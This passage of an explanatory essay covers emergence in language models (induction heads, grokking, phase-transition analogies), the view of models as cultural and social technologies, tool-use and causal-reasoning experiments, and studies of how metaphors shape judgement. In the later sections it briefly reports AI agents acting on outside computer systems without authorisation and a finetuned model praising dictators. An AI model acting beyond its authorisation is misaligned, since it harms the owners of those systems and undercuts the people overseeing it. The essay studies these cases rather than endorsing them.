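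Induction heads formed in the same window. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". One would expect both changes from a rule that copies whatever followed a word last time.

Networks with a single layer can't form ordinary induction heads, and they showed no comparable improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, in-context learning appeared there too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove the heads from their largest models, and they had only 15 training snapshots for some of these. They acknowledge that a simultaneous change, such as the network learning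 to combine its layers, could have caused both the heads and the improvement.

A later study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), found the same coincidence on an artificial task, where accuracy reached 99.99%. Blocking the first layer's direct contribution to the output lowered that accuracy by only 0.01 points, which indicates that the second layer's heads were solving the task.

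### Grokking

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described networks that fitted their training examples long before they could handle new ones. Accuracy on new examples stayed near chance until, after much more training, it suddenly rose towards 100%. The researchers called this "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

Suppose a network trains on half of the 144 possible sums of two hours on a clock face, such as 10 + 5 = 3. While it has only memorised those 72, it has to guess the other 72 and will get about 6 right. Once it has learned the rule, it will get them all right.

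*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, by the philosopher Vladimír Havlík, describes this as a possible phase transition from memorisation to understanding. The scores alone justify concluding only that the network has started to use a method that works on new cases. The 7-billion-parameter model whose test scores kept rising after its training loss had levelled off may have done something similar. But its scores improved at different times in different subjects, which looks more like a series of separate changes than a reorganisation of the whole network.

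### Is any of this a phase transition?

When iron cools below about 770°C, its atoms begin to line up and it can become a magnet. Physicists describe such a transition with a control variable, which the experimenter changes, and an order parameter, which is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The table shows what each could correspond to in a language model.

| | Iron | Models of increasing size | One model during training |
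|---|---|---|---|
| Control variable | Temperature | Number of parameters | Amount of training |
| Order parameter | Degree of magnetisation | Usually a test score | Strength of an internal structure, such as an induction head |
| Phases | Unmagnetised and magnetised | Without and with the ability | Before and after the structure forms |

Krakauer and colleagues object that temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a model stands for a vast collection of interdependent weights or text. But temperature also summarises the motion of a vast number of molecules. It is a good control variable because, at a fixed pressure and magnetic field, it is enough to predict which phase the iron will be in. Parameter count is not enough to predict a model's abilities, since one version of PaLM succeeded on tasks that larger models failed. Pre-training loss does better, but the two versions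 of Llama 2 trained on Basque had nearly the same loss and different abilities.

A test score is a poor order parameter because it measures performance but doesn't show what has become ordered. The specialised heads in BERT and the induction heads are better choices because researchers can measure them directly and check whether abilities depend on them.

The phases are the weakest part of the comparison. Iron can settle into either phase, whereas a network keeps changing throughout training. Reheating iron also reverses its change, but a developer can't reverse training by adjusting a setting. McKenzie adds that a true discontinuity exists only in an infinitely large system, so physicists who simulate small systems have to check that a transition is real. Researchers could make a similar check on language models by training networks of many sizes and measuring whether the change is sharper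 in larger ones.

Without such checks, researchers can use terms that the evidence doesn't support. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) proposes "phase transitions in semantic space" and compares the overall flow of a story to a slow variable that guides the fast choice of individual words. The idea could become an effective theory if someone could measure the flow of a story and use it to predict the text without knowing the words. For most of what researchers have observed so far, "abrupt change in training" is a more accurate name than "phase transition".

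### Have researchers found the summary variables?

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple transformer with two attention layers. The network reads a list of items, each followed by a label, and then must give the label of one of them. If each item is a list of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64.

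They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, each training step uses the entire range of possible data, and the data favour no particular direction. Ordinary training meets the second assumption only roughly, but it still produced weights with the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 quantities became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label retrieve the item before it, another makes the final query find the label whose item matches, and the last makes the network output that label. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, training went almost exactly as before, but slightly faster. They also proved that the three always appear in a fixed order and that the time needed to learn grows with the square of the list's length, so doubling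 the length roughly quadruples the time.

This is coarse-graining in the full sense, because three numbers predict the course of training and the remaining details hardly matter. But the model studied is very different from a commercial model, which has many layers and learns from real text.

The best candidates for a compact description of a large model cover only part of what it does. Persona vectors reduce a trait such as flattery to one number, which researchers can use to predict and change a model's behaviour across many subjects. These vectors are summary variables for character, but they don't explain how a model does algebra. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computations behind individual answers, they found "massive complexity" even in simple cases, and Krakauer and colleagues cite this as evidence against a compact description.

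A short description already works at the largest scale. Jared Kaplan and others showed in 2020 that a model's loss depends strongly on its size, data and computing budget and only weakly on its shape, such as whether the network is deep or wide. They compared this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking molecules. By the general definition of emergence, these smooth, predictable trends are a better example than the unpredictable jumps that researchers called emergent in 2022. The trends still don't meet Krakauer and colleagues' requirements for language models, because they don't identify any variables inside the network. Kaplan and others hoped for a theory that would explain the trends as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases.

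### The case for real emergence

Havlík thinks the arguments about scoring, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the main point, which is that a network's abilities come from the way its parts interact. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, and none can translate a sentence, but the whole network can. In his view, that makes the ability emergent in the same sense as many properties in physics and biology, whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

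Havlík relies on a form of weak emergence defined by the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which nobody can derive the large-scale result except by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, a standard example, the rule fits in a few lines, but generally the only way to find out what a pattern will become is to run it. Similarly, Havlík says, developers can't calculate what a network will be able to do from the behaviour of individual neurons, so they have to train it to find out.

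Neural networks are also extremely sensitive to small differences. He cites a study in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the result as much as randomly choosing all of them again. This happens because the layers are nonlinear, meaning their outputs aren't proportional to their inputs. If they were linear, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, and the network couldn't learn complicated patterns.

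He also rejects the idea that an ability isn't emergent if it depends on examples in the prompt. At the level of neurons, instructions, examples and questions are all patterns of activity, so he sees no reason to credit the result to the prompt instead of the network.

Havlík is right that emergence needn't be sudden. But his definition requires that there be no shortcut from the parts to the whole, while Krakauer and colleagues look for a shortcut at the level of the whole. A system can meet both criteria. For example, physicists found the laws of heat by experiment before anyone could derive them from molecules, and Havlík notes that philosophers still dispute how complete that derivation is.

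The experiments on training complicate his claim that no one can work out a network's abilities in advance. Muşat and colleagues did so mathematically for their small network. Sensitivity to the starting weights doesn't prove his claim either. The three BERT runs began with different weights and ended up as different networks, yet all three acquired grammatical structure in the same brief window. An effective theory would describe regularities like this one, which hold even when the details vary so much.

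### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that no one has shown language models to have emergent intelligence, even if the models have emergent capabilities. They define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems quickly and with little effort by adapting a few general ideas. The inverse square law is one such idea, since physicists use the same form for gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't turn one into another, so it is capable but not intelligent. The researchers suspect that a language model is more like a vast collection of calculators, which does "more with more", than like a good mathematician, who solves many problems with a few ideas.

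Krakauer and colleagues also point to how people learn from instruction. In one line of experiments, monkeys and humans learned by trial and error which of two hidden rules linked pairs of symbols, and their brain cells developed a particular pattern representing the rules. Humans could acquire the same pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

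The work on persona vectors comes closer than that suggests. A written instruction can move a model's activations in the same direction as further training does, and the instruction takes effect as soon as the model reads it. This result concerns a character trait, not the discovery of a hidden rule, so it doesn't fully answer them. But researchers could test the equivalent for rules by training one copy of a model on a rule by trial and error, explaining the rule to another copy in its prompt, and comparing the activations.

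Part of the disagreement is about the definition of intelligence. Someone who cares whether a model can prove a theorem or break into a computer may not mind how much electricity it uses or how many ideas it needs. New results in mathematics don't by themselves refute Krakauer and colleagues, who expect language models to exceed human capability in many areas. A proof that applied one compact idea in several unrelated fields would be better evidence of what they call intelligence. Their distinction between capability and intelligence helps in asking how a model reaches its results, but it is little reassurance about what the model can do.

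### What the word suggests to other readers

Developers choose a language model's training text, the size of its network and the behaviour they reward, and then spend large sums on training. Outside these fields, the word "emergent" can obscure this, because it can sound as though an ability came from nowhere. That impression fits quartz better than a language model. Havlík stresses that people build these networks on purpose, even though they can't foresee everything the networks will do.

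Havlík treats emergence as a natural process with nothing mystical about it, though the word can also suggest that an ability is beyond explanation. Krakauer and colleagues consider a claim of emergence justified only once somebody can identify the variables that explain the behaviour. The induction head is one of the best candidates for emergence in a language model, and it is also among the model's better understood parts.

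A more serious misunderstanding is that nobody is responsible for an emergent result. McKenzie describes a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which residents move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even if they want only 30% of their neighbours to be like them, neighbourhoods become sharply segregated, although no resident wants that outcome. Nobody designed that segregation, but a language model has developers who can test it, change its training or decide not to release it. In the experiments on insecure code, where "emergent" has yet another meaning, nobody trained GPT-4o to praise dictators, but people did choose the examples that led it to do so.

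## Is it more like a library or a market than a mind?

An account of a network's internal variables leaves out the people who wrote its training text and the people who use its answers. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues start from those people in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that a large model lets people use what other people have found out, and that it belongs with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They consider it a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents.

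Print and libraries are cultural technologies that carry ideas from one person to another. Markets and bureaucracies are social technologies that reduce the knowledge, wants and actions of millions of people to prices, forms and statistics that others can act on. A language model does some of both. In Farrell and colleagues' example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

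The library comparison is accurate about where the content comes from, but less accurate about how it reaches the reader. A librarian hands over a particular book with the writer's name on it, while a chatbot asked for a letter writes a new one without naming the writers it drew on.

### What a price leaves out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a price summarises knowledge that nobody has in full. In his example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it, though most don't know what caused the shortage.

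Suppose that at a price of P, buyers want 200 − 2P tonnes of tin and mines offer 2P tonnes. The two amounts are equal when the price is 50. Now suppose that either a flood reduces what the mines offer by 40 tonnes at every price, or a new factory adds 40 tonnes to what buyers want.

| | Price | Tonnes sold |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 100 |
| After a flood | 60 | 80 |
| After a new factory opens | 60 | 120 |

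Both events raise the price to 60. A firm that makes cans should use less tin in either case, so it only needs to know the price. But nobody can tell from the price alone whether the flood or the factory raised it. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, and they describe models the same way, borrowing Chiang's comparison with a JPEG.

A next-token probability loses information much as a price does. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 as the next word in a sentence, seven in ten writers may always use the word there, or every writer may use it seven times in ten. The model can continue the sentence equally well either way, but nobody can tell from the probability what individual writers do.

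Other parts of the market analogy don't hold. When the can maker buys less tin, the price changes again, so the summary stays current as people act on it. But developers retrain large language models only at long intervals because training is so expensive, as Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi note in *AI as social technology*, a 2026 Knight Institute paper that develops the argument. Buyers and sellers also lose money when they misjudge the supply of tin, so a price reflects what people will stake on their beliefs. A model reflects what people wrote, and someone who posts a false claim about tin on a forum usually loses nothing.

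Unlike a price, a model can also turn an ornate essay into plain language, or a simple argument into flowery metaphors, when a user asks. Farrell and colleagues think this ability to reorganise a whole body of writing sets models apart from catalogues and search engines.

### Can a library invent a tool?

Libraries and markets depend on people who discover things. People can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them when new evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say large models lack these capacities, based partly on earlier experiments in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). Yiu and colleagues expected language models to be good at imitation, which reuses existing knowledge, and worse at innovation, which requires finding out something new about the world.

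Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models a series of problems, such as drawing a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but only the teapot works, because you can trace around it. They asked which object goes best with a compass, to test imitation, and which would solve the problem, to test innovation.

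| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Choosing at random would score about 33% on these problems. The oldest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, scored far lower, presumably because it favored the associated object. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for inventing tools.

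Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpret the same numbers differently. The children trailed the adults by 10.5 points, and nobody concludes from this that children can't innovate, yet GPT-4 trailed the children by only 9.3 points. That 9.3-point gap is also less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems so that the answers were unlikely to be in a model's training data. They also added a second tempting object to each problem. One problem was to carry water without a glass, and the useful object was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose the cap only 10% of the time, with the objection that caps are designed to keep water out. GPT-4o chose it every time, with the explanation that an upside-down cap would hold water.

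In Gjerde and colleagues' second experiment, people solved 88.2% of the problems. GPT-4o solved 81.3%, or 86.0% when the prompt told it to evaluate each object before choosing, and the higher score was not significantly different from the human one. With nine objects to choose from instead of four, people fell to 79.1% and GPT-4o to 71.0%. The GPT models did very badly on one problem, cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people (80%) chose a ruler, but the models usually preferred a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. The researchers suggest that it may be hard to know what a thin, hard edge does to a cucumber without having handled one.

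Picking from a list is also easier than coming up with a solution that works. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 problems that required new uses for everyday objects. Prompting it to reason about what each object could do made its answers somewhat more creative, but hardly more correct. The model could suggest a plausible use without checking that the object had the physical properties the job required. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and GPT-5.2 graded its answers, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

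### Finding out how a machine works

The other experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Both the machine and the word are invented, so nobody can solve the puzzle from memory. Four-year-olds played with a virtual version and worked out its rule. Yiu and colleagues described the children's tests in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, but the models failed to infer the right kind of rule. The article gives no percentages for this comparison.

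The models had to read about someone else's tests, while the children ran their own. That difference matters for adults too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), including Gopnik, gave adults a similar machine with four objects. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests. Some of the models' trouble in 2023 may therefore have come from not being able to run their own tests.

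Samiei and colleagues let six language models choose their own tests to find out how four objects affected a machine, which only two of the objects controlled. Under an OR rule, either of the two switched it on, so testing the objects one at a time was enough to find both. Under an AND rule, every test of a single object failed, and the model had to try combinations. A model succeeded only if it named the two objects and the rule.

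| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 outscored the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it needed about ten tests, compared with about eleven for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remain below the top human players, but they defined top players as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

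The result has limits. Each model's 24 attempts were six puzzles repeated four times, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The models were compared with adults, who did worse than young children on AND rules in earlier studies where they could only watch. Models may also have read about the puzzle. Yiu and colleagues found that some systems cited the laboratory's articles on blickets, and renaming the objects doesn't change the logic. Weaker models still do poorly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a study by Dhole in which small language models improved with size but were still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

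Even so, nobody can now cite the 2023 scores as proof that language models can't pass tests like these. A defender of the library view could reply that passing them isn't innovation. Yiu and colleagues wrote that if a model trained only on text can do something, the ability can probably be acquired by imitation. This is a fair inference about such a model, but it means that no success can count against the theory, because any skill the model shows is then classed as imitation.

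The inference doesn't work for models trained by reward on tasks that a computer can check, because they no longer learn only from what people have written. Yiu and colleagues put reinforcement learning closer to truth-seeking, because such systems act and learn from the results. They found the systems they tested very limited compared with children, but none of those were language models. Farrell and colleagues count people's ratings of replies as one more form of human knowledge that the technology passes on, which is reasonable for ratings but not for automatic tests. Proofs of previously unsolved problems are also hard to describe as transmission.

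### A mirror and a normal technology

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that AI systems reflect human intelligence without having their own, as a mirror reflects a face without having one. The comparison works well for bias. If a company has mostly hired men, a system trained on its records will tend to recommend men, and the fault lies in the history as much as in the software. But unlike a mirror, which shows only what is in front of it and keeps nothing, a language model retains patterns from millions of absent people and can rearrange them at a user's request.

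The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think people can keep control of it as they do of other tools. Farrell says in a talk, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, that much recent debate has focused on this essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

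Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is about the speed of change and who is in control, so most discoveries about how a network works would not undermine it. Farrell and colleagues share their doubts about superhuman agents but think electricity is the wrong comparison. An electric motor does not contain anyone's writing, so its history offers little guidance on what happens when a company sells a summary of other people's work.

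### Who gains and who loses?

The social-technology view is most useful for questions like that one. Writers and publishers need each other, but writers want cheap distribution and publishers want cheap text. Farrell and colleagues argue that digital distribution has already made this conflict acute for local newspapers and academic journals. They expect language models to make it worse, because a few companies own systems that process all the available text at once. Calling the model a mind tends to hide the conflict, because nobody thinks a person owes money to every writer she has read.

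The Knight Institute paper shows how a summary can favour whoever controls it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Suppose, with invented numbers, that top-grade grain must be at least 90% clean. The owner of a grain elevator, which stores farmers' grain, buys one load that is 96% clean at the top price and an equal load that is 84% clean at a lower price. He mixes them, and because the mixture is 90% clean, he sells it all as top grade. He keeps the difference between the two prices on the second load, while the first farmer gets nothing for the extra quality that made this possible. Farmers at the time felt robbed by this mixing but had trouble explaining how.

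Farrell and Shalizi suspect that people will find it even harder to explain how AI has harmed them, because the categories inside a network may not match any human concept. A farmer could at least name the grade, but someone whose application a system rejects may have no name for the pattern that counted against her.

Training for good average performance tends to make a model better at common cases at the expense of rare ones. On this view, a model used to summarise 10,000 public comments on a new rule should also do well on the common complaints but may miss the one comment that reports a problem nobody knew about. Officials could test this by planting such a comment and comparing the model's summary with one by a team of clerks given the same pile, since people miss things too.

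Institutions also respond to the tools used to monitor them. Chinese provincial officials have manipulated economic statistics because their superiors judged them by the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the superiors start relying on reports from a language model, officials will try to influence the documents it uses. This makes it hard to predict whether the model will strengthen the central government or the provinces.

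### Systems that act

A library doesn't pursue a task for hours, as some AI agents can. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. Farrell and colleagues had allowed that future systems might be more like intelligent agents. But in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from human capacities, and said that making models larger wouldn't turn them into agents.

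They may have been right about size, since developers turned models into agents by adding tools and reward training, not just by making them larger. The library comparison still fits the trained weights, but not the deployed product. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the code acts on something outside itself and revises its work in response to evidence. Both abilities are on Farrell and colleagues' list of what distinguishes people from cultural technologies. It is less clear whether any current system sets itself new goals.

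The Knight Institute paper, which came out before that summer's disclosures, calls it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Farrell and Shalizi observe that people have long spoken of markets, nations and bureaucracies as if they had intentions. They add that optimisation happens during training, so a finished language model isn't an optimiser, and they cite research in which models increasingly became "hot messes" the longer they reasoned. These arguments address motive and coherence, but an incoherent agent that breaks into someone's computer can do as much damage as a determined one.

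A bureaucracy is a better comparison, because it acts on the world and can do terrible harm that nobody intended. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An agent that exceeds its instructions could be failing in a similar way, by pursuing a measure that leaves out something important. If so, the social-technology view can explain harmful action without assuming a mind. But a bureaucracy acts through people, any of whom may notice that something is wrong and refuse to go on. An agent working alone lacks that safeguard, so the comparison can make agents seem easier to stop than they are.

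Another option is to avoid choosing between tool and agent. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but gets its objectives and limits from the people who design and use it. The term doesn't imply human-like motives or moral responsibility, so responsibility stays with people. It fits a coding agent that does what its user asked, but fits less well when an agent goes beyond its limits, because the definition assumes that the limits people set still govern what the system does.

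Farrell and colleagues also point out that print and markets became safer only after long efforts to create libel laws, deposit insurance and financial regulators. Lawmakers needn't settle whether agents have minds before regulating them, just as nobody had to settle that question about markets before insuring bank deposits. But they do need to know which kind of system they are regulating, because rules modelled on libraries would cover what a system contains and who may use it, but not which other computers it can reach.

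## Do these analogies change what people expect and decide

Rules modelled on libraries would leave that gap only if the comparison influenced the people who wrote them. Lawmakers might instead decide what they want first and pick an analogy to match. A bad analogy would then do little harm. Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change a decision by giving people the same facts with different metaphors. Some of the best-known experiments are about crime.

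### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people to read a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one with the same crime figures that described it as a virus infecting the city. Participants then said what Addison should do. Coders who didn't know which version a person had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and social reform, such as improving schools or reducing poverty.

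Beforehand, 28 other people had said how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. They all wanted to catch the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Gentner's account of analogy suggests that people would carry the relations in a metaphor over to crime. If so, the beast metaphor should lead people to favor more enforcement, and the virus metaphor more reform.

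The table gives the results of five experiments. In the last two, participants chose an issue to investigate instead of proposing a solution, and "enforcement" there means they chose the police or the prisons.

| Where people met the metaphor | Answers counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
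| Only in a word task before the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

A single metaphorical word at the start of the report shifted answers about as much as a metaphor used throughout. But the word had no effect when people only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading, so having beasts or viruses in mind isn't enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor changes how people interpret what they read next.

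Few participants noticed this influence. When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, only 3% of people in the first experiment named the metaphor. The great majority chose the crime figures, which were the same for everyone.

### Does the effect hold up?

In their next set of experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a list of policies to choose from. The metaphors still affected the choices, even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

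Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up that version and found no such effect. They added a neutral report that called crime simply a "problem". They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could suit either metaphor and might strengthen whichever one the report used. In two of their four experiments, participants ranked the policies both before and after reading the report.

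Each person's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement measures among their top two choices. In the Netherlands, the average for 253 people rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards. Among 259 Americans, it rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the choice of metaphor made no detectable difference.

Samples of this size can easily miss a small effect, so the fourth experiment had 1,026 participants. The average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. In the published counts, 53% of people put an enforcement measure first after the beast, 55% after the virus and 56% after the problem. The difference between beast and virus has a margin of error of about seven points, so an effect as large as the 17 or 18 points found in 2011 is very unlikely in this set-up, but an effect of a few points is still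 possible.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that opinion on crime had shifted and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They stress that researchers need up-to-date information about people's opinions and carefully controlled materials. That is reasonable, since a policy that seemed tough one year may seem ordinary a few years later. It also means the effect depends on details that a writer explaining AI can't control. One well-placed word may sway some readers, but the evidence doesn't support expecting a large shift every time.

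### A toddler or a trained professional

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested metaphors for an AI product. In the study, 140 people planned a trip from Montreal by messaging what seemed to be a chatbot, but trained workers wrote the replies, a method called a Wizard of Oz study.

Before the conversation, most participants read a description comparing the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A fifth group read no metaphor. Other people had rated the toddler and the teenager low in competence and the other two high. The workers didn't know which description a participant had read, so they couldn't adjust their replies to it.

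The table compares the two levels of competence on scales from 1 to 5. The last row comes from a separate study of 80 people who read a description but never used the bot.

| | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
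| Interest in trying it, without having used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People expected less from a bot described as less competent, but after using it they rated it higher than bots described as more competent, although the service was equally good. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the gap between what people expect and what they get. How competent the metaphor made the bot sound accounted for about 12% of the variation in willingness to keep using it. Metaphors that suggested warmth made people more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85) but had no significant effect on whether they wanted to keep using it.

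In another study, with 120 people, willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. Of the five metaphors, only the toddler clearly stood out, and each group had about 20 people. The statistical tests in the study of people who hadn't used the bot don't fit its stated sample of 80, so its averages are more reliable than its significance levels.

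A modest description therefore pleases users but attracts fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert description attracts 60 people in 100 and half of them stay, while a toddler description attracts 20 and four-fifths stay. The expert bot ends up with 30 users and the toddler bot with 16. A company can therefore gain users by promising too much, even though it disappoints more people. As a compromise, Khadpe and colleagues suggest starting with an impressive description and lowering expectations once the conversation begins.

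These results come from short sessions in which capable people did the bot's work. A system that often failed might confirm low expectations instead of exceeding them. None of the metaphors described how a language model works, but similar reasoning may apply to those that do. A correct proof might impress people more if they expect a parrot than if they expect a superhuman mind, and a miscounted letter might disappoint them less.

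*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) cites a later experiment that used language models themselves. That study, by Chen and others (2026), reports that presenting the models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. A companion is another human role, and people who attribute feelings to a model won't necessarily rely on its advice.

### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to supply their own metaphors. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

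The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%. Libraries made up 5%, mirrors 4% and thieves only 0.5%. No group corresponds to a simulator or a compressed file. The group closest to a system with emergent order is living things, including plants and ecosystems, at 2%. The question was about AI in general, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

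To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues put a blank in place of "AI" and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there. The score was

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

and they counted a metaphor as human-like if A was above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "He is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". The score depends on wording, so it can't separate a person who thinks AI cares about its pupils from one who only means that it supplies answers.

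The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers, search engines and mirrors became rarer. A warmth score, based on how close a metaphor's meaning was to warm or cold words, rose by 41%, and a similar score for competence fell by 8%.

The warmth figure needs more caution because the automatic measure rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so the percentage also depends heavily on the starting value. A rise from 0.05 to 0.07 and one from 0.5 to 0.7 are both 40%, but the second is ten times as large.

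Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the metaphors predicted trust. Demographic details and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, while those who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more.

This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Good experiences with a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend. Every participant also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, which could have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Women and non-binary people also used human-like metaphors more often than men but trusted AI less, so such metaphors don't always accompany trust.

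### The simulator and emergence framings

None of these experiments tested what readers conclude when they are told that a model is a simulator, or that one of its abilities is emergent. The crime studies show only that a metaphor can sometimes affect a judgement, and the chatbot study shows only that a description can set a standard for a product.

To test the simulator framing, researchers could show three groups the same transcript of a chatbot threatening a user. The first group would read beforehand that the network simulates characters, the second that it is an agent with goals, and the third a plain description. Researchers would then ask all three groups whether the threat revealed a lasting goal and whether the company should withdraw the product. The simulator framing should make people less likely to see a lasting goal. If it also made them think the product was safe, that would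 be worrying, because even a threat made in character can do harm.

A test of "emergent" could be even simpler. Half the participants would read that an ability "emerged" as a model grew, and the other half that it "appeared after the company enlarged the model". Both groups would then say how responsible the company was for the ability. If the word leads readers to overlook the developers' choices, as the discussion of complex systems suggested, the first group should hold the company less responsible.

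Steen and colleagues' experience suggests using a neutral version and a large sample. They calculated that they needed at least 967 people for a good chance of detecting a small effect in a design with three framings.

### How an analogy becomes a rule

Some policies closely match the metaphors people use for a problem. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point to the "war on drugs" that Ronald Reagan declared in the 1980s, which brought longer sentences for drug crimes. In Chicago, an epidemiologist ran a crime-prevention programme that treated violence like an infectious disease and concentrated on stopping its spread. Such examples can't show whether the metaphor produced the policy or only helped to win support for it.

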